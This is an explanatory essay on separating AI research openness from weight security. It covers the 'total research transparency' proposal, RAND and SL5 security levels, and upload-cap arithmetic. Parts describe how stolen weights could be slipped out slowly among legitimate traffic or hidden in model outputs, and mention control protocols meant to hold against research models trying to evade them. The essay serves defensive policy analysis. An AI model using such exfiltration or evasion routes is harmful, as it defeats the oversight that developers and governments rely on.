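# Publishing AI algorithms and research openly while securing model weights and sensitive data

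## Code, data and weights: what can be published separately

AI developers can publish some parts of their work and keep other parts secret. Some proposals would require companies to release the code, methods and safety documents behind their most advanced systems, while securing the trained models and part of the training data. The most detailed is "total research transparency", which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, set out in July 2026 as part of *AI 2040: Plan A*. No government has adopted it. Any such rule depends on the fact that AI development produces several separate objects, and that a person can have one without the others.

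### The parts and their uses

Olmo 3 is a convenient example because Ai2, a non-profit research institute, released every part of this language model in late 2025. A language model produces text one fragment at a time by computing which fragment is likely to come next.

Ai2's *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a text corpus of about 9.3 trillion tokens, or word fragments, from web pages, scientific papers, computer code and encyclopedias. The team drew a mix of nearly 6 trillion tokens from it for the main stage of training. Someone with the data can train another model on it, search it for the likely source of something the model wrote, or check whether it contains questions from a published test that inflated the model's score.

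The architecture is the design of the network: how many layers of arithmetic it has and how they connect. Training code runs the data through the network in batches and adjusts the network after each one. The settings, which researchers call hyperparameters, fix details such as the size of each adjustment. Good settings cost money to find. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3*, the model's technical paper, that they ran each of the later training stages several times to compare settings. Architecture, code and settings together make up a recipe, which can't produce text by itself but lets someone with data and hardware build a similar model. The recipe's holder can also take a single algorithmic insight from it, meaning a technique or piece of design know-how that makes AI systems better or cheaper to build, and use it elsewhere.

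Running a model requires its weights, the numbers it learns in training. The larger Olmo 3 model has 32 billion. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and modify the model without the original data or training code. Modifying it usually means fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on new examples. People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) reports that the display maker BOE built an industrial model from freely available Chinese ones, using data from its own production lines. Fine-tuning can also remove a developer's safeguards. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which well-meaning users did this by accident, and stresses that nobody can recall weights after release.

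A training run also produces checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training, and logs of how the run went. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, from November 30, 2026, presents five small models with 1,707 checkpoints between them. Researchers can use these to find when an ability appeared during training, or to restart from that point with a different method. Logs let outsiders compare their own runs with the original. A leading company's logs of failed experiments would also be useful to a rival, which could avoid repeating them.

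Finally there are documents about safety: test results, accounts of the safeguards, and sometimes a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. An invented and much shortened example:

- Claim: customers who use this model through the company's website cannot get it to break into a protected computer network.
- Evidence: twenty professional testers tried for a month, and the model never got past the second of the five steps that a break-in requires.
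- Argument: a break-in needs all five steps, and customers get the same model behind stricter filters than the testers faced.

The parts a person needs depend on what they are trying to do. Anyone can question the argument by reading the paper, but questioning the evidence requires the test instructions and transcripts, and perhaps fine-tuning the model to see whether a little more training gets it to step three. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly observes that training data may help explain an open model's outputs, while replicating the model requires nearly all of its components, plus knowledge of the development process.

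### Why the parts come apart

A method is hard to keep secret because it is mostly an idea, and a researcher who changes jobs can carry a training technique in memory. In his 2017 paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom counted the movement of staff and interns as an important route by which ideas spread between AI labs, alongside papers and code.

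When the Beijing company Moonshot AI put its model Kimi K3 online, Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that its weights take up 1.56 terabytes. A long technical report contains perhaps half a megabyte of text, so the weight file is around three million times as large. A file that size has to leave a building through a cable or on a disk, and a security team can watch both.

The size of a weights file would protect it little if anyone with the recipe could quickly produce an equivalent. Olmo 3, for which nothing is secret, gives an idea of the cost. Ettinger and colleagues report that about 56 days passed between the start of training and the evaluation of the 32-billion-parameter "Think" model, on a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips. Pretraining, the long first phase on general text, took about 47 of those days. At two dollars per chip per hour, the 56 days would cost $2.75 million,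 while downloading the finished weights costs almost nothing. The $2.75 million covers only applying a recipe the team had already settled, with no substantial research along the way.

Olmo 3 is also small by current standards. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that K3's successor has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 104 billion of them active at a time. Ai2, by contrast, pretrains the smallest Olmicro model in about a day on a single machine with eight chips. Publishing the recipe and data for a model that small comes close to publishing its weights. The gap between the two is widest for the largest models, which are also the ones that worry people most.

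Bostrom argued that if all developers have the same algorithms, or even the same source code, they will differ mainly in computing power and data. Publishing methods therefore leaves an advantage with whoever has the most chips and, if data stays secret, with those who hold it.

### Four ways to combine them

In principle a developer could open or close each part independently. In practice four combinations matter here.

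| Arrangement | Weights | Training data | Code and methods | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything open | public | public | public | Ai2's Olmo 3 and Olmicro |
| Weights open, data closed | public | secret | partly public | Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Nearly everything closed | secret | secret | mostly secret | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Methods open, weights closed | secret | partly secret | public | none at the frontier; total research transparency would be one |

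Ai2 opens everything for scientific reasons. Its *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) argues that trust should come from independent researchers examining the evidence, and outside groups have already used Olmo's data and checkpoints for research that would have been difficult or impossible with closed models. Olmo 3's larger model came close to the best open-weight models of similar size when it appeared, but it is far smaller than Kimi K3.1 Pro, so Ai2's experience is weaker evidence of what full openness would do with a frontier system.

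"Open weights" means weights that anyone may download, whether or not the code and training data are public. Companies and journalists often call such models "open source". Özcan and colleagues object that the phrase overstates how much the developer has disclosed, since nobody can rebuild a model from scratch without its training code and data. Moonshot released K3's weights and also released a technical report and key parts of its training infrastructure, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), which does not list training data among the released materials.

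Moonshot had a plain commercial motive for giving away its model weights, the most expensive thing it had made. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that the company stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling K3 because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. Public weights let other firms run the model on their own machines, which spreads it further than Moonshot's hardware could. The developer can attach conditions through a licence, but these are hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Chinese military users had adopted Meta's open-weight models despite an explicit ban in the licence.

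Users reach closed models through a website or a programming interface, while the developer controls the weights and decides who may alter the model. Xinhua reported that Kimi K3 ranked third in overall intelligence on Artificial Analysis's tests in July 2026, behind two closed models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The closed models' lead over Kimi K3, which anyone could download, was not wide.

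### From publishing to withholding

Ten years ago, an arrangement close to the table's last row was normal. Bostrom described leading developers as working with a high but not maximal degree of openness. Researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences and posted it online, sometimes with source code. Companies allowed this largely because secrecy would have made it harder to hire good researchers, who wanted to publish partly to build a reputation with future employers.

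OpenAI, which Bostrom mentioned as a new organisation with openness built into its brand, became less open between GPT-2 and GPT-4. In 2019 it held back the largest version of GPT-2 for some months over fears of misuse. In 2020 it described GPT-3 in a long paper but kept the weights private and sold access to the model. Its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 also left out the architecture, the model's size, the make-up of the training data and the training method, citing competition and safety. The leading American developers still keep the weights of their best systems private, while several Chinese companies publish theirs.

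*Clopen AI*, by the AI safety researcher Viktoriya Krakovna (2016), was an early contribution to the debate about which parts of AI research should be open. It argued that complete openness and complete secrecy both looked very bad, and that developers could decide separately whether to publish each kind of information. Krakovna distinguished strategic information, such as goals and forecasts, from technical information, such as papers, data and source code. Papers and data seemed more useful to science than code, and less dangerous because it is hard to reconstruct working code from them. Krakovna considered it extremely unsafe to release all the code needed to run a human-level AI, since anyone with enough computing power could run it. One suggestion was to publish the code for the objective function, which defines what the system optimises for, and withhold the code that does the optimising,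 so that the public could judge the goal without being able to build the system. This division fits today's language models poorly, because their pretraining objective is simply to predict the next token, and most of the behaviour people care about comes from the data and later training.

Bostrom also judged different kinds of openness separately. Sharing safety techniques was "unambiguously good", as long as it did not give away too much else. Openness about goals and governance was generally welcome. Openness about capabilities would help society prepare, but might intensify competition between developers. Sharing science and source code was harder to judge. It would spread useful technology in the near term, but Bostrom feared that close to the arrival of very advanced AI it would narrow the gap between competitors. If the leading team needed six more months to build and test a way of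 controlling its system, it could take that time with a long lead, but with rivals just behind it would have to give up first place, possibly to someone less careful.

Openness also has advantages. It can make competition closer, which makes it less likely that one small group will monopolise the benefits of AI. Outsiders may also help more with safety than with performance, because poor performance soon becomes obvious, while developers can more easily fool themselves about whether a system is safe. Bostrom considered starting open and closing later, to gain the early benefits of openness and avoid its later drawbacks, but noted that a developer that keeps the option of closing cannot credibly promise to share.

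Neither Krakovna nor Bostrom lists weights among the things to open or close. Krakovna's fear that anyone with enough computing power could run a dangerous system now applies mainly to the weight file, which a developer can guard while publishing the code that produced it. This removes much of the case against open code. Bostrom's argument about the race still applies, because rivals who can read each other's methods will still have only small leads over one another, at least if they have comparable hardware and nothing else holds them back. Under total research transparency, developers would publish the category that Bostrom found hardest to approve, but governments would also limit the pace of development. What would the public, the companies and their governments gain and lose if developers published their methods and guarded the rest?

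## Total research transparency: a design for who sees what

Total research transparency is part of Plan A, the AI Futures Project's plan to slow down AI development, published the year after its widely read forecast *AI 2027*. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the plan had six authors, including Thomas Larsen and former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, who said companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights".

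The AI Futures Project presents the plan as a year-by-year story that runs to 2040, but calls it a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the story, the American and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence by ten years, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. Superintelligence here means AI that is better than the best humans at everything, as well as faster and cheaper.

### The agreement and its requirements

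As Scott Alexander explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two governments would first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, then locate the existing chips and move nearly all of them to datacentres that both sides can audit. *Plan A* estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. Companies would keep training models in these datacentres, up to a capability limit that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s they would pause at about the level of top human experts and use models at that level to work out how to make stronger ones safe.

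In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), Kokotajlo described four principles behind the plan: publishing the research, buying time, spreading AI across many companies and countries, and making progress reversible. Reversibility means destroying the newly built datacentres if the agreement collapses.

The AI Futures Project sets three requirements for any transparency rules under such an agreement. One is that the US and China must be able to verify each other's compliance without trust, so each needs to know what computations the other's chips perform. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours halting frontier AI development altogether, proposes a way to do this in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*. Devices called network taps would copy the traffic between machines, and inspectors would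 check random samples of it on computers with no outside connection. The samples could show whether a site was training a model or only running one, and whether it ran only approved models.

Model weights must also be secure against theft by a state. A leak would make misuse easier and speed up covert AI projects that break the agreement. The authors don't think a leak would necessarily be fatal, but they expect this level of security to become necessary once models match top human experts.

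Finally, the public must keep its access to frontier models. The authors call direct use perhaps the most important form of transparency, because people learn much more from trying a model themselves than from test results and descriptions.

The three requirements don't oblige anyone to publish research. According to the authors, two other arrangements would also satisfy them: filtered transparency, in which auditors inside a secure site release partly redacted reports, and algorithmic security, in which the researchers cannot leave the site either. The authors prefer publication because they worry more about bad regulation than about covert projects. Someone more worried about covert projects could accept all three requirements and still reject total research transparency.

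### Two kinds of datacentre

An inference datacentre would only do inference, which means running finished models to answer requests. It would host chatbots, robot-control models and nearly all AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks over many steps. Customers could send any request, but only verified outputs from approved models could leave the datacentre, so that nobody could pass off a piece of the weights as an answer.

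Under the proposal, companies would train new models and run experiments in R&D datacentres. Each would be a campus where several technology companies own and operate their own buildings, much as they do now. Auditors from both governments would use monitoring devices to make sure that every company's machines kept logs. Kokotajlo said on Lawfare's *Scaling Laws* podcast in August 2026 that inspectors might also come from countries such as Singapore and Switzerland.

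The authors consider R&D datacentres much more dangerous than inference datacentres because somebody could use one to start an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems and progress keeps accelerating. Separating the two kinds of datacentre would mean little if a company could secretly train a model in an inference datacentre. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that engineers could make such training extremely inefficient by limiting how much data the chips there can exchange, since training requires chips to exchange a lot of it.

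Finished weights have to reach the inference datacentres. They are so large that this requires a high-capacity link, unlike the narrow connection through which research reaches the public. An attacker could therefore target the weights at these datacentres too.

### Three databases

Each R&D datacentre would sort its records into two internal databases. An opaque database would hold the weights, some of the datasets, some of the hyperparameters and the activations (the intermediate numbers a model computes while it runs). No human could view its contents directly, including employees of the company that trained the model. This is stricter than normal practice at a company that keeps its weights only from outsiders. *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026), an essay by a researcher at METR, which evaluates frontier models for dangerous abilities, notes that customers' data would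 be as protected from company staff as from the public.

The word "total" suggests more openness about training data than the design provides. The proposal would keep "significant fractions" of the data inside. In the comments under *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* (2026), one author wrote that most of the training data would be in the opaque database. Only AI systems could audit it fully. Outsiders could therefore read the whole procedure for training a model, but not most of the data it was trained on.

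Everything else would go into a transparent internal database: the code, the prompts given to models, and the models' chains of thought (the reasoning they write out before answering). People inside the site's security boundary could read all of it, but the public and AI researchers who work elsewhere could not browse it.

The third database would be open to everyone and would record all information that enters or leaves the R&D datacentre, including what company researchers do on the machines and what members of the public ask to see. Anything in the transparent internal database could end up there if somebody requested it, but a file that interested nobody might stay inside for years. The proposal nevertheless predicts that almost all algorithms would become public immediately, because so many people would want them.

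### One request, from start to finish

Suppose that a university researcher suspects a new model of having learned to flatter its users during one particular stage of training. The company has a checkpoint from just before that stage and another from just after it. An invented experiment could go like this:

1. The researcher buys computing time inside the R&D datacentre and sends in a program that puts the same 500 questions to both versions. The public database records the program as it enters.
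2. The machines load the two checkpoints from the opaque database and run the program. The researcher never sees or receives the weights.
3. The answers and their scores go into the transparent internal database.
4. The researcher asks for all the scores and fifty of the answers. They leave over the site's outgoing connection, and a copy goes into the public database.

A member of the public could also watch a training run's loss curve, which tracks the model's errors as they shrink, or have an AI inside the site read the internal database and write a short report on a field of research. Under the proposal, anyone who buys compute would have the same access to frontier development as the company's own researchers. That would be an enormous change for a university, although a company could still afford far more experiments. Rivals could also read a university researcher's program and results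 before the researcher had written them up, a loss that academics would care about.

The outgoing connection would be limited to about one megabyte per second to slow down anyone trying to copy out the weights. That is plenty for a technical report, but bandwidth would be scarce if thousands of people wanted logs and transcripts at the same time. Under the proposal, users would bid for bandwidth in a continuous auction to send their material out.

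A winning bidder could choose what to send and get it sooner, but would gain no exclusive rights, because the public database would hold a copy that anyone could read for free. Everyone would therefore have a reason to wait for somebody else to pay, and material that matters to only a few poorly funded people might come out last. A company could also try to delay an embarrassing log by outbidding its critics, but it would have to pay to fill the connection with other material, and the public could see it doing so.

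### What operators log when people use models

Research can be published without publishing conversations with chatbots. The proposal divides model use into three tiers by risk, with different rules about records. In the proposal, a "trajectory" is the full record of an AI agent's steps. Under zero data retention, which some AI companies already offer, the operator keeps no copy of the customer's conversation with the model.

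| Risk tier | Uses | Where the model runs | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme | research on AI itself | R&D datacentres, on machines that auditors have verified can only run models | the R&D site's own logs, including prompts and chains of thought |
| High | building robots, chips or chipmaking equipment; research relevant to engineered pandemics | inference datacentres | operators must log every trajectory |
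| Lower | chatbots and most business use, such as medicine, law and architecture | inference datacentres | zero data retention allowed, but in its full form only for models behind the frontier |

Models that do AI research would run at the R&D sites because they need direct access to the machines they experiment on. They would work under control protocols, which are security measures designed to hold even if the model is trying to get around them. In the lowest tier, models would still refuse some requests and automatic filters would check for misuse, even where the operator keeps no records.

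Safety researchers at the R&D datacentres would want to study how models behave in real use. Guards would therefore physically carry all the high-risk trajectories to them, along with some of the lower-risk ones that operators had kept.

### Monitored inference and state surveillance

Kokotajlo told Lawfare that customers' use of models "is not surveilled any more than it is today". *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) disputes this, pointing out that the plan puts nearly all AI use into datacentres where governments can physically tap the traffic and read it as plain text. The plan also predicts that the whole economy will run on AI, with people using it to start businesses, design products and plan election campaigns. A government that can read all of this can read nearly everything of importance. The essay compares this to giving the state physical access to every file on your computer.

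Zero data retention is supposed to prevent such abuse, but *Is it Actually a Deal?* finds the protection thin. It cites caps on the amount of computing power that could run under each privacy rule worldwide, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip:

- 100,000 with zero data retention for consumers
- 100 million with a "probabilistic" version of it
- 100 billion with no such protection

Full privacy would cover about a millionth as much computing power as the unprotected category. The 100,000 chips are roughly a hundred times the size of the cluster that trained Olmo 3, but the entire world would have to share them. The plan would also ban new advanced open-weight models, which people could otherwise run on their own machines. It contains elaborate mechanisms to stop either country from abandoning the slowdown, but the essay's author finds few that would stop a government from quietly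 dropping the privacy rules.

The writer Ramez Naam made a broader form of this complaint in a response that Zvi Mowshowitz collected in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026). Naam accepts that Plan A is intended to prevent authoritarianism, but says its proposals violate at least the spirit of the US Constitution's protections for free speech and against unreasonable searches.

In reply to *Is it Actually a Deal?*, Kokotajlo argues that surveillance would be worse if the US raced ahead, slowed down only a little, or tried to sabotage China's AI programme, because fewer companies and countries would have frontier AI and the public would know much less about how companies train it. Of the options the plan discusses, only a complete shutdown of frontier development could plausibly be less frightening in this respect. Kokotajlo also conceded that the plan would still work reasonably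 well without the ban on open weights, and with zero data retention for a much larger share of use.

Another reader pointed out that the US government can in theory already spy on conversations with closed models, and with open ones that run on large cloud services, so the only real loss would be models that people run themselves. The essay's author answered that smaller firms also use open weights to offer private services, which protect even people who don't normally use them, much as encryption does, because anyone can switch if they need to. Another commenter contrasted the plan, which would give the government direct access through the hardware, with current law, under which it can compel a company to hand over recorded conversations when it has good reason to suspect wrongdoing.

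Kokotajlo's comparison may well be right, but it doesn't address enforcement. A plan can be better for privacy than a race and still lack any means of holding governments to their promises. The offer to drop the ban on open weights also carries a risk. When a reader warned that terrorists would then engineer pandemics, one of the plan's authors agreed that this would probably happen eventually, and hoped that better defences would prevent the worst outcomes.

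The objection is much stronger against the slowdown agreement than against publishing research. Governments would inspect inference datacentres to check that nobody was secretly training models there, and they would need to do this under filtered transparency too. A country could require its companies to publish their methods without intercepting any customer's conversations. *Is it Actually a Deal?* welcomes the idea that outsiders should understand how companies train their models, although its author is unsure about this way of doing it.

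### Support, opposition and a fallback

Kokotajlo and Larsen, who co-wrote Plan A, have described the importance of total research transparency differently. Kokotajlo called it "in some sense, the foundation of the deal" on Lawfare. When a reader of *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* doubted that companies and states would ever accept it, Larsen answered that it was "NOT a load bearing part of Plan A" and that weaker transparency rules would fit the plan too. The two statements are compatible if Kokotajlo meant transparency in general. The agreement cannot work unless the American and Chinese governments see what happens in each other's datacentres, but it could work if the public did not. Publication can therefore be judged separately from the rest of the plan.

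Some people like the transparency proposals better than the plan as a whole. Mowshowitz, who does not endorse the plan but thinks it deserves serious work, reports that Boaz Barak of OpenAI disagrees with parts of it but called its push for more transparency and wider access an element to love. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, was glad that the plan was friendlier to open source than earlier proposals, but was too unsure how soon superintelligence might arrive to back a slowdown outright. Nate Soares of MIRI called the plan the best concrete vision of a positive future so far, but doubted that it would work as written. He hopes instead that attempting it would persuade world leaders to shut down frontier development. Mowshowitz also quotes warm praise from Ryan Greenblatt, but this counts for less as outside support because Greenblatt is one of the plan's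 six authors.

The METR researcher's support for the idea in *Total research transparency would be nice* comes from METR's recent experience of questioning OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta for a report on the risk of losing control of AI. METR had to show in advance that every question was relevant to that risk, so it could not simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Company lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and for months only a small group within METR could discuss all of them. Total research transparency would remove these obstacles, but the essay calls it "a very tall order". Governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up very valuable secrets, and the US would have to surrender much of its lead over China. The researcher expects the world to settle for something more limited, based on outside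 auditors.

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, rejects the whole plan, especially compulsory publication. Krier calls compulsory publication bad for business and intellectual property, expects it to discourage companies from finding new algorithms, and considers it misleading to present a plan that bans open weights as openness. The AI Futures Project replied that the plan was meant to discourage new algorithms, and that training code and data are far easier to audit than weights. The auditing argument is weaker than it sounds because most of the data would stay in the opaque database.

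Other critics think the proposal is too open. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement wanted governments to restrict advanced AI research to people with security clearances and punish anyone who spread it, as the US has long done with sensitive radar technology. A co-author replied that such restrictions on speech would probably make it harder for the public to assess AI risks and safety cases, but was open to them if there were the political will and a way to limit the harm.

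In a comment on *AI 2040 Plan A* (2026), a reader on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, objected that governments could not undo total research transparency once they had enacted it. Because it is so uncertain which policies are right, the reader preferred plans that people can amend later. This objection seems to me the hardest to answer, because it holds even if the plan is right about everything except its forecast of how publication would turn out.

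A government could begin with filtered transparency and move to full publication later, but if it began with full publication, it could restrict access only to future research, because people would already have read the rest.

The authors expect the leading AI companies and much of the US executive branch to oppose total research transparency. They told 80,000 Hours that they put the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at 5 to 20%. Kokotajlo now thinks the US should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, rather than wait for an international agreement before doing anything important.

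## Keeping weights secure while research is public

Under total research transparency, the operators of an R&D datacentre would have to send research to anyone who wanted it while keeping the weights inside. A leak of the weights would be serious because many of a model's safeguards are not part of them. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of a report by the AI company Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only by invitation. Fable, the version on general sale, has more filters around it to block dangerous requests, but anyone who stole its weights would have Mythos.

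### Five levels of security

The usual standard for judging weight security is *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by RAND, an American research organisation. Drawing on interviews with about thirty experts, the report lists 38 ways of getting at a company's weights, from exploiting software flaws to bribery and armed break-ins. It also defines five security levels, each based on the attackers it should withstand.

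| Level | Should withstand | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | amateurs, and untargeted attacks by more experienced hackers | access controls, multi-factor authentication |
| SL2 | most opportunistic attacks by professionals | weights only on servers, never on laptops; logs of all sensitive access |
| SL3 | criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | staff can use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult |
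| SL4 | most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | hardware limits on how fast data can leave; chips that protect the weights while using them |
| SL5 | most top-priority operations by the most capable states | a completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone; eight independent layers of security |

Each level includes everything below it. A company can guard its main servers perfectly and still have the weights stolen from a forgotten backup, so strength in one area doesn't make up for weakness in another. The top two levels, SL4 and SL5, cover many of the same attackers but differ in how much effort those attackers make. SL4 should stop the kind of operation a leading state can run more than a hundred times a year, and SL5 should also stop the kind it reserves for a handful of targets.

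The upper levels are educated guesses. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but some thought SL3's measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

RAND still uses the five levels, but *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) renames them "weight security levels" to distinguish them from a new scale for protecting research methods. It describes weights as easier to protect than methods, because a company can keep weights on a few secure servers.

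*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) has since made SL5 much more specific. It is a first draft of requirements, written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with security staff from leading AI companies. The requirements are meant to defend against an attacker equivalent to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, who can spend several years and up to a billion dollars on an operation. The task force wants companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft starts with buildings and chips because these take years to prepare.

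The draft describes a network with no connection to the internet or any other outside network. The network contains "weight enclaves", each in a single facility, which hold the weights and every machine that needs to read them. Only code that staff have tested and cryptographically signed can run there. Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, and anything too large for that limit has to travel on encrypted disks.

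An R&D datacentre under total research transparency would break the first of these rules, because it would have a permanent outgoing connection to the public. It would also run the public's programs. A program that only queries a model could stay outside the enclave and receive answers through a narrow interface. But a researcher who wants to fine-tune a checkpoint or study its internal workings needs code that reads the weights, and the draft would require someone to test and sign that code first. With thousands of outside customers, this review could easily become slow or careless. The draft also requires operators to screen incoming data for hidden attacks, which Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge nobody can yet do reliably against sophisticated adversaries.

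Companies are unlikely to build all this on their own. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, argues that only governments can provide some of what SL5 requires. It also argues that companies have little reason to pay for the rest, because each extra layer costs more while much of the benefit goes to society. Plan A would at least involve governments from the start.

But governments might also steal weights. RAND mostly assumes that a foreign state is trying to copy them secretly, and warns that protecting them is much harder for companies in countries whose intelligence services use state power at home. Limiting the outgoing connection would not stop a government that can send soldiers to take the disks.

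### What companies say they meet in 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026 describes protection against most non-state attackers, including criminal groups and corporate spies. The report excludes state programmes that specifically target the company, about ten other groups with state-level resources, and "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have or can request access to systems that process weights. RAND's SL3 does cover insiders, so Anthropic's stated aim falls somewhat short of SL3. Anthropic's controls include limits on how fast data can leave sensitive systems and a rule that a second employee must approve requests for access to weights.

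Some critics doubt that the company achieves even this. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* points out that a promise to withstand corporate espionage teams must include those of Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all offer Claude through their own cloud services. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's 2026 policy recommends a higher standard for the industry as a whole, naming RAND's SL4 and calling for protection against insiders, including the chief executive.

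According to rud.is, Anthropic said in August that no frontier developer could yet withstand the most capable state attackers. Anthropic can't inspect its rivals' defences and has an interest in not looking worse than they do, but its claim fits the SL5 Task Force's draft, which treats SL5 as a goal for the end of the decade. OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief both contributed to that draft.

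In May 2026 Anthropic wrote in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* that it was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years, when powerful AI might already exist. By October it had built prototypes of its main research systems under extreme security, mostly to measure how much the security reduced productivity. It had put less work into the physical security these systems would also need.

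The weights would therefore need better protection than Anthropic, at least, can offer today. Filtered transparency and algorithmic security would need the same protection, so this gap is a problem for the whole slowdown agreement and is not a reason to prefer keeping research secret.

### How much the upload cap protects

Under the proposal, data could leave an R&D datacentre at about one megabyte per second, or about 86 gigabytes a day. At that rate, a two-terabyte weight file would take about 23 days to transfer, even if it used the whole connection.

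That would be easy to notice, because nobody else's logs or results would get out for three weeks. A more careful thief would use a small share of the connection and hide the file among ordinary material, which takes much longer:

| Weight file | Whole connection | One tenth of it | One hundredth of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger Olmo 3 model, about 64 GB at two bytes per weight | 18 hours | 7 days | 74 days |
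| Kimi K3, 1.56 TB | 18 days | 6 months | 5 years |
| A 2 TB model | 23 days | 8 months | 6 years |

The cap protects small models poorly. Thiergart and colleagues note that such limits work only if the weights are much larger than the data that legitimately has to leave. Stealing the weights would also take less time if several sites held copies and each had its own connection, or if the thief accepted a less precise copy, which is smaller.

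A slow theft would be more worthwhile under Plan A than it is today. At the current pace of AI progress, a model that took six years to steal would be obsolete by the time the theft was complete. During the plan's pause in the mid-2030s, a stolen model would stay close to the frontier for longer.

The cap only slows a theft, so somebody still has to notice it. The public database would help, since it would log everything that enters or leaves the site. Auditors could look for results larger than the experiment needed, or rerun a program inside the site to see whether it produces the same output. Members of the public could search the records too. Catching a theft halfway through would still help, because half a weight file is of little use by itself.

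Publishing everything that leaves also has a drawback. A thief who got the weights past the checks would not need to receive them directly, because anyone could download them from a free database along with the legitimate research.

Thiergart and colleagues want a limit strict enough to keep the weights from leaving even if nobody notices an attempt to steal them. A two-terabyte file would take ten years to send at full speed under a cap of about 6.3 kilobytes per second, some 160 times lower than the cap in the proposal. That would still let out about a thousand long technical reports a day, at half a megabyte each, so most methods could be published under a much stricter cap. The public would lose bulky material such as transcripts, detailed logs and the results of large experiments, which outsiders need to check a company's claims.

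Some of the experts RAND interviewed considered such limits an extremely useful protection that hardly affects legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. The figures above suggest that the disruption depends mostly on whether people want to publish findings or raw records.

### The wide channel and the inference datacentres

The cap can't apply to the channel that carries finished weights to the inference datacentres, so an attacker who controlled that channel could bypass the cap. At ten gigabits per second, the two-terabyte file that takes 23 days on the public connection would arrive in under half an hour.

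The channel should therefore lead only to approved sites and carry only encrypted files. For connections between facilities, the SL5 draft requires two encryption devices in a row from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the data. Thiergart and colleagues still aren't sure that any long-distance connection can withstand the most capable states, so the draft requires large transfers between enclaves to travel on disks. Disks would suit Plan A quite well, because companies release new models only occasionally and guards would already be carrying records of model use in the other direction.

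Encryption protects the weights on their way to the chip, but the chip has to decrypt them before it can use them. With confidential computing, the chip decrypts them internally and blocks access from the rest of the machine. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that this was the right next step. Thiergart and colleagues say current products don't go far enough for SL5, because Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the computer's main processor for part of the protection, and manufacturers don't promise that the hardware will withstand physical attacks.

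Once the weights arrive, a cap on total output would no longer help much. If an inference datacentre sent 200 bytes of text per second to each of a million customers at once, its normal output would be 200 megabytes per second, which would add up to the size of the weight file in less than three hours. The operators would have to check the content of what leaves, so the proposal allows only verified outputs from approved models.

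One way to verify an output is to give the same request to a trusted machine with the same weights and compare the answers. A piece of the weight file sent in place of an answer would look nothing like the trusted machine's answer. Models choose their words partly at random, so the checker has to accept a range of answers, which leaves a little room for hidden information.

Anthropic has built a prototype that runs on its commercial service and checks whether outputs come from a particular set of weights. While developing it, the company began to cryptographically sign all model text in its internal traffic, which has revealed one rare, harmless fault. The prototype shows that such checks can work on a real service, but a state trying to fool them would be a much harder test.

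Public access to models may be the weakest point in this arrangement. RAND's version of SL5 exempts models in commercial use from complete isolation and calls for more research on how to protect them. The SL5 Task Force's draft covers training and internal use, on a network with no publicly accessible parts. Plan A requires both public access to frontier models and weights that are safe from states, but neither SL5 document explains how to achieve both, and keeping research methods secret wouldn't solve this problem.

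### Kerckhoffs's principle

Whether publishing an R&D datacentre's software helps attackers is similar to a question cryptographers have argued about since the nineteenth century. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy steals its design. Only the key needs to stay secret. The method of a modern cipher is in textbooks, and the key might be a random 256-bit number.

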